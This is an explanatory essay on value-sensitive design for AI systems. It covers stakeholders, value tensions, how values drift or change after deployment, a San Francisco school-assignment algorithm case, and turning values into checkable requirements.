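# Value-sensitive design for AI systems: revisiting values and keeping stakeholders involved after deployment

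## What value-sensitive design is

Value-sensitive design (VSD) is a method for designing technology that accounts for human values throughout the design process. Its practitioners study the values at stake, the people a technology will affect and the technical options together, and use what they learn about each to correct their understanding of the others. Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington developed the method from the 1990s onward, working on projects including web browsers, office displays and planning software. Researchers have since applied it to artificial intelligence.

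*Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman and Hendry, 2019) traces the method to a 1992 paper in which Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn analysed human and machine agency and its implications for responsible computer design. The name dates from a 1996 article. In 1999 Friedman and Kahn joined the computer scientist Alan Borning in Seattle, where they set up a Value Sensitive Design Lab. The US National Science Foundation funded two workshops, in 1999 and 2000, that brought together people from computer security, philosophy, psychology and design around a common research agenda.

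By that time computing researchers had written a good deal about privacy, ownership and bias, mostly as separate subjects. Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (2006), saw a need for one framework that could handle all of them. Related traditions did part of this. Participatory design, for example, involved workers in designing the systems they would use, but it was chiefly concerned with workplace democracy. VSD was meant to apply to homes, schools, commerce and public life as well, and to cover any value, with most weight on the moral ones.

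Value-sensitive design also distinguishes values from usability. Friedman and her co-authors borrow the usability expert Jakob Nielsen's example of a system that asks people claiming unemployment benefit many personal questions and checks their answers for inconsistencies. Such a system could be pleasant to use, but people might still reject it as an invasion of privacy.

### Values, stakeholders and tensions

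In value-sensitive design, a value is what a person or group considers important in life, with emphasis on what matters morally. The first part of this definition is very broad, and the 2006 chapter includes morning tea and clean air among the things people value. The moral emphasis comes from the current working definition in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017). Drawing on moral philosophy, the founders hold that facts about what people want do not settle what designers ought to support. This point causes problems later on.

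Direct stakeholders are the people and organisations that use a system or its output. Indirect stakeholders use neither, but the system affects them. For example, designers of medical records systems often thought hard about insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses, but too little about patients, the indirect stakeholders whose privacy was at risk. One person can belong to both groups, such as an urban planner who uses a traffic simulation at work and lives in the city that the resulting plans will change. Since almost anybody could count as an indirect stakeholder, Friedman and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, giving priority to those whom the system affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat.

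A value tension arises when serving one value, or one group's values, sets back another. The founders' best-known example is an experiment with "augmented windows", large screens that showed office workers a live view of a public plaza. The researchers hoped the screens would improve the workers' health, mood and creativity. They then noticed that people crossing the plaza were appearing on the screens without knowing it, so they surveyed 750 of these passers-by and interviewed 30 more at length. More women than men worried about their privacy, whether the pictures went to a nearby office or to Tokyo. *Teaching responsible engineering and design through value-sensitive design* (Gammon, Zolyomi and colleagues, 2024) describes using the case in the classroom and includes the research team among the indirect stakeholders, since its members bring values of their own.

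The founders advise designers to treat a tension between values as a constraint on the range of possible designs, and to choose one side over the other only as a last resort. Tensions can arise within a single person as well as between groups or nations. Friedman and colleagues noted in 2017 that tensions can also shift, because the balance among a group's values may change over time.

### The three investigations, and a browser

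Value-sensitive design consists of conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, which a team repeats and combines. An early project on web cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, shows what each investigation produces. In 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that 59% of the websites collecting personally identifying information neither told users nor asked for their consent. In a Harris poll that year, 88% of users wanted sites to ask for consent. In the cookie project, Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and their colleagues set out to build informed consent into the browser.

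They began with a conceptual investigation, in which a team works out who the stakeholders are, which values matter and what those values mean. Definitions count for a lot here, because two teams can use one word for different things. "Trust" may mean the expectation that a machine will perform correctly, or a relationship in which one person is vulnerable to another and believes the other means no harm. For informed consent the team drew on the Belmont Report, the American guidelines on research with human subjects, and arrived at five criteria:

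- disclosure: the user receives accurate information about likely benefits and harms;
- comprehension: the user interprets that information correctly;
- voluntariness: nobody controls or coerces the choice;
- competence: the user has the mental, emotional and physical capabilities to consent;
- agreement: the user has a clear opportunity to accept or decline, and can withdraw at any time.

The team then used these criteria to investigate the technology. A technical investigation either examines how existing mechanisms help or hinder a value, or produces a new design. Millett, Friedman and Felten took the first approach in *Cookies and web browser design* (2001), tracing five years of changes to Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer from 1995. Both browsers had improved, but six problems remained. For example, the browsers displayed some facts about a cookie but not the harm or benefit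 of accepting it. Internet Explorer users who wanted to refuse third-party cookies had to decline them one at a time. The default setting in 1999, as in 1995, was to accept every cookie without telling the user.

For the second form, the team then added a sidebar to Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape's browser. Whenever a site set a cookie, a coloured entry appeared in the sidebar, red for third-party cookies and green for the rest. Clicking an entry opened a tool for inspecting and managing that cookie. Users could stay aware of cookies through their peripheral vision and look closer when they wanted to.

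In empirical investigations, researchers study the people around a technology using any social science method, from interviews to heart-rate measurements. The cookie project's team ran trials during development and found that users who face constant requests for consent grow numb to them, or become so annoyed that they accept or refuse by rote. Consent then fails even if a browser formally meets all five criteria, so the team added a sixth, minimal distraction, to its definition of informed consent.

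The project persuasively demonstrates how the three investigations inform one another. The team used the concept to find faults in the browsers, redesigned them to address those faults, and revisited the concept because of the trials. But it was an easy case, because the method's inventors ran the project, started from a single value they had chosen, and could rewrite the product's source code.

### Values in use

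In VSD, a technology's features are understood to make some values easier to realize and others harder, while what happens depends on the goals of the people who use it. VSD's founders call this the interactional stance. They reject two simpler positions, that designers permanently build values into a technology and that social forces alone determine what it does. A screwdriver suits screws and can also serve as a pry bar or a weeding tool, but it makes a poor ladle. A sidebar can make consent easier, but it cannot make people read it. An online calendar that displays everyone's appointments in detail supports accountability within an organisation and makes privacy difficult, though colleagues still decide what they enter.

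People also change the technology. They use a first version, designers revise it, and the cycle repeats, as with software updates. Accounts of VSD sometimes overlook this. Gammon and colleagues write that designers embed values in the things they make, whether they mean to or not. That is compatible with the interactional stance only if "embed" means making a technology more likely to support a value, without guaranteeing that the value will be realized.

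### A ready-made list, or the stakeholders' own words

The 2006 chapter gives teams a table of thirteen values that system design often affects, with a short definition and references for each. Nine of them rest largely on two traditions of moral philosophy, one concerned with duties and rights, the other with consequences: privacy, autonomy, trust, accountability, informed consent, human welfare, property, freedom from bias and usability for everyone. Friedman and colleagues include the other four (calmness, courtesy, environmental sustainability and identity) because they are relevant to system design.

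A list like this can raise matters that nobody would mention in an interview, and shared definitions let research teams compare results. Friedman and colleagues present the list as a prompt and say it is incomplete, naming compassion, creativity and cooperation among the missing values. But they make a bolder claim in the same chapter, that people everywhere hold certain values but express them differently. For example, Inuit families living in an igloo have no separate rooms, but their conventions secure some forms of privacy. They present this as an empirical finding about some values and concede that others belong to particular cultures.

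Borning, who co-wrote that paper, reconsidered parts of the approach six years later. *Next steps for value sensitive design* (Borning and Muller, 2012) argues that VSD overclaims, and that this puts off people who might otherwise adopt it. It recommends tempering VSD's position on universal values, putting its lists of values in context, and giving both participants and researchers a clearer voice in published studies. In practice, a team working from the thirteen headings may interpret whatever people say as an instance of one of them.

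The alternative, asking stakeholders, has its own weaknesses. *Reconceptualizing the Notion of Values in Design Talk* uses discursive psychology, the study of what people accomplish by talking, to examine interviews in which designers answered questions about values. The paper challenges the idea that values are preferences inside a person's head that a researcher can collect by asking. The founders of value-sensitive design had already met part of this difficulty. People cannot directly reflect on some of the concepts they hold, so the 2006 chapter recommends asking about a hypothetical situation or a recent action, and then asking why. For example, an older person might say that relatives may know she has visitors, but not who they are. Asked why, she might answer that a new friend is none of their business, which tells the interviewer something about privacy that a direct question could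 have missed. But the researcher needs a prior idea of what privacy involves to interview this way, so the method still needs conceptual analysis. Also, a value that many people sincerely report may still be one that designers ought not to serve.

UrbanSim is a simulation that helps planners and citizens compare the long-term effects of roads, railways and zoning. Its developers committed to three values: fairness, accountability and democracy. They left the rest to the stakeholders, who could choose from a large set of indicators those that matched their own concerns, such as walkable neighbourhoods or room for business to expand. The Value Sensitive Design Lab's account of the method, *About VSD*, distinguishes the values a project commits to from those of its stakeholders, and both from the designers' personal values. This division is sensible, though someone still has to choose which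 values the project commits to.

Recent work mixes the approaches in much the same way. *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026) started with a conceptual analysis of the direct and indirect "parties" to AI design tools. The researchers used this analysis to draw up a first list of values for pilot participants and to identify tensions to probe in interviews, but they did not treat it as data. *Building a "-Sensitive Design" Methodology from Political Philosophies or Ideologies* (2026) proposes a general method for deriving the values from a political philosophy. It is modeled on capability-sensitive design, which combines VSD with Martha Nussbaum's theory of the capabilities people need for a decent life. Values derived this way have a stated justification, at least for people who accept the philosophy.

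### Who counts as a stakeholder

Designers also have to decide whose values to consider. In *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) examine the consequences of VSD's definition of a stakeholder. They imagine a tool that predicts for sentencing judges how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They then state VSD as two premises: a person is a stakeholder if and only if they interact with the tool or it affects them, and designers should value a person's perspective if and only if that person is a stakeholder. In the thought experiment, they vary who the person is.

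A judge qualifies as a stakeholder, and so does the owner of a for-profit prison, who earns more if the tool overestimates risk and courts lock up more people. The definition doesn't distinguish financial interests from moral claims, so it gives a design team no grounds for excluding the owner. A legislator, however, may not qualify. Angry voters could soon make an ordinary legislator feel the tool's effects, so the paper imagines a "divine alien legislator" whom the people of Earth have legitimately elected but who lives light-years away and has no personal stake in anything that happens here. The definition excludes this legislator, even though its job is to make policy about such tools.

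In practice, teams consider only "key" stakeholders, and Ajmani and colleagues object that VSD lets researchers choose who these are. They try two solutions. The first, from organisation studies, includes only people to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation, which excludes the prison owner. It is also supposed to include the legislator, but that argument is weaker, because an election gives a legislator authority over the tool rather than making the legislator someone to whom it owes something. The second keeps the broad definition of a stakeholder but uses critical race theory to rank systematically marginalised people first, so a previously convicted person from a racial minority takes precedence over the prison owner.

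VSD's defenders can answer some of this criticism. The 2017 survey already asks designers to justify including a group, and says that their reasons for leaving one out can be equally important. Knowing who profits from a tool's errors is also useful, and a team can record the prison owner's gain without giving it any weight. Much of the paradox comes from the second premise, which assumes that every stakeholder has a perspective designers should value. The criticism is still partly right, because VSD requires designers to give reasons for their selection but offers little guidance on which reasons are good.

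### What AI adds

A socio-technical system is a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that make it work. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, describe its building blocks as technologies, human agents and institutions (social rules, from statutes to habits). Their example is an algorithm that a government agency uses to find possible welfare fraud. Its developers can test it against a fairness metric, but such metrics conflict, and choosing among them requires knowing which people are most exposed to unfair decisions. Even with a well-chosen metric, the fairness of the whole system depends on whether officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, whether the agency prioritises catching fraud or avoiding false accusations, and whether citizens can object, supply evidence and appeal to someone independent.

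Van de Poel proposes that AI adds two further building blocks to socio-technical systems: artificial agents and technical rules. Artificial agents adapt to their surroundings without needing intentions of their own, whereas older socio-technical systems adapted only through the people in them. This description fits software that keeps learning in use better than a model whose parameters stay fixed after training. Technical rules regulate how artificial agents interact with one another and with other technologies, much as social rules do among people. Kudina and van de Poel conclude that designers' work now includes the institutions around the technology. They can design some of these institutions, but others are too complex, and for those they can at most plan an intervention.

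Value-sensitive design (VSD) brought to AI systems an early assumption that a team can find the relevant values and build them in before launch. The first feature its founders claim for the method is that it is proactive, shaping a technology early in the design process as well as throughout it. Friedman and colleagues, following the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, likewise list early attention to values among the convictions that VSD shares with related approaches. The founders always had reservations about the assumption. In their 2006 chapter, they warn that unanticipated values and conflicts often emerge after deployment, and they recommend a flexible architecture. UrbanSim's programmers accordingly kept its component models separate so that they could add new ones as new concerns arose. But the warning is one of several tips for technical work. It covers what engineers should build,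 but not who should look for new values once people are using the system.

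## Why values settled before launch need to be revisited

Even if a design team studies its stakeholders carefully and builds for sensible values, its system may serve different values a few years after launch. The system may have drifted from its design, people may have found unexpected uses for it, or their values may have changed. These causes often occur together, but each needs its own remedy. For example, retraining a biased model doesn't provide the explanations that the public has started to expect with each decision.

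### When a system departs from its design

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, distinguishes between the values that designers intend a system to serve, the values it embodies, and the values it realizes, or serves in actual use. A system embodies a value if its designers built it to serve that value and their design makes it do so when people use it properly. A sea dike embodies safety from flooding. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, though its designers meant it to. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing because nobody designed it for that.

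The distinction helps identify what needs to change. A product can fail to serve a value despite its designers' good intentions, and a single bad outcome may not mean that the design is at fault. One fatal crash does not prove that a self-driving car's design is unsafe, since freak conditions or misuse could have caused it. If the design is sound but the results are poor, people may need to change how they use the system. If the design does not serve the intended value, the designers have to change it. If the harm comes from something nobody anticipated, they have to revise the intended values, perhaps by adding freedom from bias after a system has discriminated.

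Van de Poel's definition gives an odd result for harms that nobody intended. A recommender system that keeps its users in filter bubbles, where they see only views like their own, does not embody untruth, because no designer aimed at that. He answers that once such a harm keeps recurring, the designers become obliged to prevent it, and if they leave the system unchanged, it fails to embody a value that it should. This seems right about responsibility, and it means that the judgment of a system can change while its code stays the same, because its designers have learned what it does.

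Software that learns in use can also depart from its design without anyone deciding that it should. Van de Poel says that such a system "disembodies" a value when it adapts so that it no longer serves that value under normal circumstances. Adaptation can also help a system keep serving a value in conditions its designers did not expect. Designers can guard against harmful adaptation by restricting what the system may learn, making some of its rules unchangeable, or monitoring it and redesigning it when necessary. Johnson and Verdicchio discuss an extreme case, Microsoft's Twitter bot Tay, which picked up habits of speech from the people who wrote to it. After a coordinated effort by internet trolls, Tay was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down in less than a day.

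Other failures are much harder to notice. *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) describes a hypothetical tax department that builds a neural network to help officials find fraud. The network takes in facts about each tax return, such as the amount owed, the exemptions claimed and any earlier suspicion of fraud, possibly along with the taxpayer's age, sex and address. It then gives a yes or no on whether an official should look more closely. It might learn by imitating experienced officials, or from feedback on which examined returns turned out to be fraudulent.

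A team that wanted this network to be free from bias would start by leaving out ethnicity, and would then have to consider leaving out postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. It would also check that the training data were representative and, if the network imitated officials, that it was not copying their prejudices. Umbrello and van de Poel argue that even then the network might behave as though it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote and nobody could easily derive from its variables. They call such bias emergent, because it is an unforeseen result of how the network learned, and opaque, because people may not detect it by inspecting the network. They think the department could make bias less likely by instructing the network to optimise for a fair selection of cases as well as for the amount of fraud it finds.

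The example shows that a team cannot confirm that a network is free from bias by examining its design alone, and has to look at the decisions the network produces. But the example is imaginary, and much of what it describes could happen during training, so it is not evidence that networks drift after launch. A network whose weights stay fixed after training could be biased on launch day and remain just as biased for years. Drift in the strict sense requires a network that keeps learning, as the version with feedback could. That network gets data about fraud only from the returns that officials examine. If it begins to send officials to one neighbourhood, most of the fraud in its new data will come from there, and it will send them back.

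In *From tech wars to tech culture wars?*, a study of conflicts over the values in generative AI, Koenig and Rone (2026) observe that values often enter AI systems unintentionally and at different stages of the life cycle. A record of the original designers' intentions is therefore a poor guide to the values a system now embodies.

### Uses that nobody has decided on yet

A design team can resolve some uncertainty through research. If it is unsure whether nurses will trust an alarm, it can interview nurses or run a trial. Philosophers call this epistemic uncertainty. Ontological uncertainty concerns future uses that are not yet determined, so there is nothing for research to discover. According to *Digital platforms and responsible innovation* (de Reuver, van Wynsberghe and colleagues, 2020), value-sensitive design has traditionally treated uncertainty about values as epistemic.

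They argue that this assumption fails for digital platforms for two reasons. A platform connects groups of people, who decide for themselves how to interact, and it lets outsiders add to it. The maker of a phone's operating system cannot know which apps developers will write in five years, since the developers don't know either. A platform's owner can impose rules, but strict control discourages the developers and users the platform needs, and competition leaves little time to think the rules through before launch.

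On eBay, for instance, people have advertised children, spouses and partners for sale. The taxi platform Uber is a more instructive case. Its designers had tried to prevent discrimination by giving drivers and passengers identifying information about each other only after both had accepted a ride. In a randomized trial in Boston that de Reuver and colleagues cite, Uber drivers cancelled more than twice as often on passengers with African American-sounding names. The design had moved the discrimination from the offer to the cancellation. Uber's rating system also led some drivers who feared biased ratings to avoid certain areas or groups of passengers, and so pass the bias on. However, a study in Los Angeles found that ride-hailing brought reliable service to neighbourhoods that taxis had neglected, with smaller racial differences in waiting times.

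Reports of sexual assaults by Uber drivers raised a question that the designers' original values did not cover. De Reuver and colleagues argue that Uber needed to recognise a further value, which they describe as preventing the platform from becoming a vehicle for violence against women. They argue that freedom from bias does not describe the problem, because the violence would be no more acceptable if men suffered it equally. Safety alone doesn't capture it either, since part of the wrong lies in the targeting of women.

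Some of this looks like epistemic uncertainty rather than true indeterminacy. Taxi drivers discriminated long before Uber existed, and a researcher who had studied them could have predicted that some would cancel once they saw a name. The effect of the ratings would have been harder to predict, because it arose from drivers' guesses about passengers' motives. A team can seldom tell in advance which kind of uncertainty it faces, so the distinction is most useful as a reminder that even thorough research may be incomplete. De Reuver and colleagues extend their argument to machine learning, robotics and AI. It applies much more strongly to a model that will attempt whatever its users type than to a classifier that sorts parts in one factory.

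### Values that change

Even a stable system with predictable users can stop reflecting what people think matters. Van de Poel noted in *Design for value change* (2018) that the literature on VSD had given this little attention. *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023), which came from a Delft project that van de Poel also worked on, distinguishes five types of value change.

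| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability became a core value in the design of energy technologies only with the energy transition. |
| An existing value becomes relevant to a technology | Studies found that noise from wind turbines can harm the mental health of people nearby, so health became a concern in turbine design. |
| The priority of a value shifts | Car designers first concentrated on protecting drivers and passengers, and later gave more weight to cyclists and pedestrians. |
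| The meaning of a value changes | People once thought of privacy mainly as having a space of their own, and now think of it more often as control over information. |
| The specification of a value changes | The European Union outlawed battery cages, so housing for hens has to meet new requirements for animal welfare. |

Value change differs from value tension because it happens over time, though a change in priorities will alter how a team should resolve a tension. The types of value change also overlap. Van Der Weij and colleagues concede that the car example could equally be a new specification of safety that now includes bystanders. The classification still helps a team judge how much work a change will cause. A new specification may alter a single requirement, whereas a new meaning can leave a team with a product that meets every requirement but doesn't serve the value as people now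 understand it. For example, encrypting all of a device's data does little for people who object to having its camera pointed at them over dinner.

That objection comes from the real case of Google Glass, camera-equipped glasses introduced in 2013. *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) uses the case to explain why values change. It draws on the American pragmatist John Dewey and treats values as tools for evaluating situations. People carry these tools over from earlier experience and share them, to some extent, with their society. On this view, a value is like a hypothesis that has worked before and is tested again in each new situation.

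The process begins with what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, in which people feel that something is wrong but cannot yet say what. Google had promised wearers of its glasses control over their own data, which matched the prevailing idea of privacy. But the people around them, on dates, in cinemas and in gym locker rooms, could not tell whether the glasses were recording. At first they felt uneasy, and some spoke of the end of privacy. The prevailing idea did not account for this unease, so they began to ask what privacy meant in this situation and arrived at broader conceptions that included the courtesy of not watching strangers too closely.

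Van de Poel and Kudina distinguish three outcomes of such an inquiry. The new interpretation may apply only to the case that prompted it, as it mostly did with Google Glass. It may also spread to other situations and change the value generally. They give the European "right to be forgotten" as an example. After years of people losing jobs over old photographs and convictions, a 2014 court ruling against Google helped to establish a right to have some information removed. Finally, if no existing value helps, people may develop a new one. Foresters coined the term sustainability in 1713, but it became a widely shared value only in the late twentieth century, when environmental damage had shown the limits of older ideas of progress.

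*Understanding technology-induced value change* (van de Poel, 2022), a summary written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, gives explainability as an example from AI and presents it as a response to the opacity of machine learning. A plausible reconstruction is that people once had little cause to name the availability of reasons as a value, because an official who refuses a benefit can usually give a reason, good or bad. Once a model could produce accurate decisions that even its developers could not explain, people noticed the lack of reasons, and accuracy did not make up for it. Van de Poel calls explainability only "somewhat" new, and one could also describe it as an old demand for accountability applied to new machines. The right to be forgotten is open to the same doubt, since a British law of 1974 already allowed people to leave some convictions behind them. For a design team it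 matters little which description is correct, because a system built before the demand arose will not meet it in either case.

How often a team should expect such changes depends on what counts as a value, and researchers disagree about this. *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) reviews the main positions. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz recognises ten universal values and holds that their relative importance can change but no new ones can be added. Ronald Inglehart, a political scientist, holds that people form their values before adulthood and that societies change mostly as one generation replaces another. Geert Hofstede estimates that cultural values take 50 to 100 years to change, barring extreme events. Few software products stay in use long enough for changes this slow to require a review, but other studies have found faster shifts. Van de Poel and Kudina report that health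 and safety gained importance relative to privacy and economic welfare early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and that part of this shift later reversed. The slow estimates also concern very general values. The meaning of a value for a particular technology, and the requirements that follow from it, can change within a few years, as they did for Google Glass.

People in a society also do not all change their values at the same time. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* stresses individual experiences of ethical uncertainty and links value change to polarization, with groups left to reconcile incompatible sets of values. A team that returns to its stakeholders may therefore find more disagreement than it did the first time.

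### A school-assignment algorithm in San Francisco

*Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi, 2021) describes a real case in detail. In 2011 the San Francisco Unified School District adopted a matching algorithm to assign children to public schools. The city's neighbourhoods were heavily segregated, so its schools would be too if children simply attended the nearest one. Families could now rank as many schools as they liked, anywhere in the city, and the algorithm matched children to schools to satisfy these preferences as efficiently as possible. Elementary schools with too few places gave priority to siblings of current pupils, then to children from the areas with the lowest test scores. Children who lived nearby also got some priority.

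Robertson and colleagues applied VSD retrospectively. They read the district's policies and the economics literature to identify the values the algorithm was supposed to serve, and sorted them into four groups: transparency, predictability and simplicity; equity and diversity; quality schools; and community and continuity. To find out what happened in practice, they interviewed 13 parents, analysed 128 posts from 12 Reddit threads, and examined the applications of 4,594 children due to enter kindergarten in 2017.

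Economists had good theoretical reasons to expect the algorithm to be transparent, because it follows an explicit procedure and is strategy-proof, meaning that a family cannot get a better result by misreporting its preferences. But none of the parents interviewed felt they clearly understood it. Parents called it "the lottery", and many believed it was mostly or entirely random, although chance only broke ties. They had 72 elementary school programmes to research, and one parent compared the school tours to a full-time job. Some still tried to game the system, following contradictory advice from other parents to rank as many schools as possible or to rank only two. Families with priority for underserved areas listed 5.5 schools on average, while other families listed 11.6. This may mean that better-off families strategised more, but families with priority also had less reason to write a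 long list, since 96% of them got their first choice.

That figure makes the system look very fair compared with 58% for everyone else, but the children with priority still enrolled at schools with weaker English results. On average, 45.0% of third-graders at those schools met the state's expectations in English, compared with 57.2% at the schools other children entered. The priority did help, since the average for schools in their own neighbourhoods was 31.6%, but it could not help a family get to a distant school. One mother without a car said a counsellor suggested a school three blocks uphill for her kindergartner, who had special needs.

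The results were no better for the other two values. Competition for pupils was supposed to push weak schools to improve, but parents judged schools by reputation, by test scores that largely tracked wealth, and sometimes by racial and class stereotypes. Popular schools had far too many applicants while others struggled to fill their places. As for community, some schools lacked room for all the children in their catchment areas, and some neighbourhoods had children spread over all 72 programmes.

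In December 2018 the San Francisco Board of Education concluded that segregation had increased since the algorithm was introduced, although the first goal had been to reverse it. Many schools were more segregated than their neighbourhoods. The Board voted to stop using the algorithm and design a new system, and the redesign was still under way when the researchers interviewed parents in 2020.

Van de Poel's distinctions show that the district had two different problems. The algorithm arguably embodied transparency but did not realize it. The procedure was explicit, but people could not find or trust an explanation of it, and better information might have helped. The algorithm never embodied diversity, and no explanation could have corrected that, because families' preferences were already segregated by race and income. An algorithm that satisfied those preferences efficiently would produce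 segregated schools even if every family used it exactly as the designers intended.

The study has limits, some of which Robertson and colleagues acknowledge. Of the 12 parents who gave their background, only one reported a low income, none identified as Black, and all lived in households where somebody had a degree. The interviews therefore explain the frustrations of educated parents better than the choices of the families the priority was meant for. The study also lacks a comparison with a similar city, so it cannot show how much of the rise in segregation the algorithm caused.

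The case also complicates the argument for revisiting values, because the problem was mostly that the designers had made wrong assumptions about how families live and choose. The algorithm did not learn, families used it as intended, and the district's goals had been consistent for decades. Robertson and colleagues think talking to people early could have exposed some of these assumptions, so better preparation would have removed part of the need for revision. But they expect surprises after any amount of preparation, because every algorithm relies on a simplified picture of the world, and they want stakeholders to have ways to raise concerns throughout a system's use. Some of those concerns will be about the technology's purpose. Under one rival conception of equity, for example, resources would go to schools in underserved children's own neighbourhoods, which a better matching algorithm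 cannot achieve.

### The Collingridge dilemma

San Francisco took seven years to decide on a replacement. David Collingridge gave the standard account of this kind of delay in 1980. People can easily change a technology early in its development, when they know little about its consequences. By the time they know the consequences, so much depends on the technology that it is hard to change. If he is right, it may be too late to fix the problems that a review after launch finds.

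Platforms are especially prone to the problem because they become more useful as more people join. Users who dislike how Facebook handles privacy often stay because the people they want to reach are there. De Reuver and colleagues argue that teams should repeat VSD's investigations throughout a platform's life and keep the design flexible enough to act on the results. They admit that this may be hard but consider it the only viable course. They also acknowledge that fundamental changes become impractical once other companies have built on a platform, so they recommend small adjustments at its edges, such as new conditions of access for developers or a different rating system.

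This answers part of the dilemma. Frequent reviews should catch some problems while they are still easy to correct, and Uber could change how its ratings work without rebuilding everything else. But in San Francisco the main fault was in what the algorithm optimised, a central design choice. Smaller adjustments, such as the priority for underserved areas, had already proved too weak. The Board could order a complete redesign because it ran the system and no outside businesses had built on it. Many owners of AI systems have less freedom to do this, so the dilemma remains a strong reason to do the early work well and to launch on a small scale where possible.

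### An excuse for lower standards

If developers can revise a system's values after launch, they can also weaken them. A company that promised privacy at launch might announce three years later that its users' values had changed, and cite the millions who click "accept" as evidence. Critics can at least hold a company to fixed commitments.

Pragmatists can reply with Dewey's point that when people desire something, this only raises the question of whether it is desirable, so clicks are where an inquiry starts. Van de Poel likewise separates descriptive accounts of value change, which explain why people come to value different things, from normative ones, which ask whether the change is for the better, and he allows that some changes are moral regress. People's behaviour may not even show what they want. He cites the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's work on female genital cutting, which is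 widespread in countries such as Sudan and Burkina Faso although surveys there find low support for it. People may go along with a practice they dislike because they believe that everyone else approves. Users of an intrusive app could similarly assume that the others accept it because nobody objects.

The reply is sound as far as it goes, but the pragmatist theory does not clearly distinguish between a problem that has been solved and one that people have grown tired of complaining about. An inquiry ends when the situation no longer feels unsettled, which can happen in either case, and van de Poel and Kudina say that the values used to judge this may themselves change during the inquiry. A company that conducts its own inquiry has an interest in confusing the two cases. One safeguard would be to require stronger reasons for weakening a protection than for adding one. Another would be to give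 somebody outside the company authority over the decision.

Standards can slip even when values are never revisited. San Francisco's schools grew more segregated although the official goals were admirable and hardly changed. Revisiting a value can lead to a stricter requirement, as it did for battery cages.

### Whether values can be "in" a system

Much of the argument so far has described values as something designers embed and systems embody, a description Johnson and Verdicchio reject. They distinguish AI as a computational artefact, meaning code running on machines, from AI as a socio-technical system. They argue that code cannot contain values, because values are social and open to interpretation, and that people attribute values to a system because of what it does in a particular setting. They prefer to speak of co-production, in which technology and society continually shape each other.

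Johnson and Verdicchio's best example concerns advertisements for jobs in science and engineering. The advertisements were deliberately gender-neutral, but a social network showed them to fewer women than men. The network sold advertising space by auction, and other advertisers paid more to reach young women, so showing them a job advertisement cost more. The bias arose from the code together with the advertisers' budgets and their ideas about who buys things, so a programmer searching only the code would not have found it. Johnson and Verdicchio interpret the story of Tay in the same way, counting the users who taught the bot to be racist as part of the system.

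Van de Poel's critics also challenge him with the case of the Iron Dome, Israel's anti-missile system. They imagine that its designers intend it to defend Israeli lives, that it does so, and that Hamas then finds a tactic that defeats it. They ask whether the system has lost the value even though nobody changed its code. Van de Poel can answer that a system embodies a value only relative to proper use under normal circumstances. When circumstances change, the system can stop realizing the value while its design stays the same. If the new tactic becomes normal, the old design no longer embodies the value and needs revision. This answer is coherent, but it makes embodying a value depend on a system's surroundings as well as its design, which is close to what his critics wanted.

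The two sides are also closer in other respects than their vocabulary suggests. Kudina and van de Poel also look beyond the code, and VSD's interactional stance already rules out the idea that a design guarantees a value. The word "embed" does encourage people to treat a value as a component that a team can install and consider finished, and the criticism helps counter that habit. But the idea of embodied values is still worth keeping for a practical reason, because a regulator or a hospital has to judge a system before anyone has used it, when there are no effects to which people could attribute values.

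A more lasting disagreement is about whose view counts. Van de Poel ties a system's embodied values to its designers' intentions. Johnson and Verdicchio point out that Israelis see the Iron Dome as protection while others may see it as a tool of hegemony, and that people who never use a system may have good reasons for their view of it. If reviewers only checked whether a system still served its designers' values, they would miss these people's views.

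## Turning stated values into requirements that can be checked and changed

Suppose a housing association plans to use an AI system to sort tenants' repair requests by urgency, and everyone involved agrees that the system should be fair. A year after launch, a tenant complains that it is not. Agreement that the system should be fair is not enough to settle the complaint, because the tenants meant equal waiting times while the supplier tested for equal error rates. Whoever reviews the system needs a more exact requirement to check it against.

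Value articulation means stating which values matter for a system and what they mean in its setting. Value specification then translates each value into norms, and the norms into checkable requirements. In practice, a team elicits values from stakeholders, defines them for the setting, specifies them, decides which take priority and records the results. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) divide the work similarly in their account of value-based engineering, which combines VSD with software engineering and moral philosophy. They warn that teams struggle to combine ethical requirements with functional ones and to measure how ethical a system is. The order of the steps can vary, because people who try to write a requirement often discover that they have not understood the value and have to go back to stakeholders.

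### The value hierarchy

The usual tool for specification is the value hierarchy, which Van de Poel set out in 2013. It has a value at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Norms state what people should aim for or avoid in a particular domain. *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values* (Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the hierarchy with an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease. The value is well-being, and one norm is to make flare-ups less likely. The corresponding requirement is that the app calculate the probability of a flare-up and recommend ways to prevent it.

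That requirement describes a function, and a reviewer could confirm only that the function exists. The housing association could write something easier to test:

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Value | Fairness |
| Norm | Tenants with equally urgent faults should wait equally long, whatever language they write in. |
| Requirement | Within each urgency class, the median waits for requests in English and in other languages differ by at most one working day, measured monthly. |

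Each level specifies the one above it. Specifying takes judgment, since fairness does not logically imply anything about languages, and another team could defend a limit of half a day. The team also has to know the setting, in this case that many tenants do not write in English.

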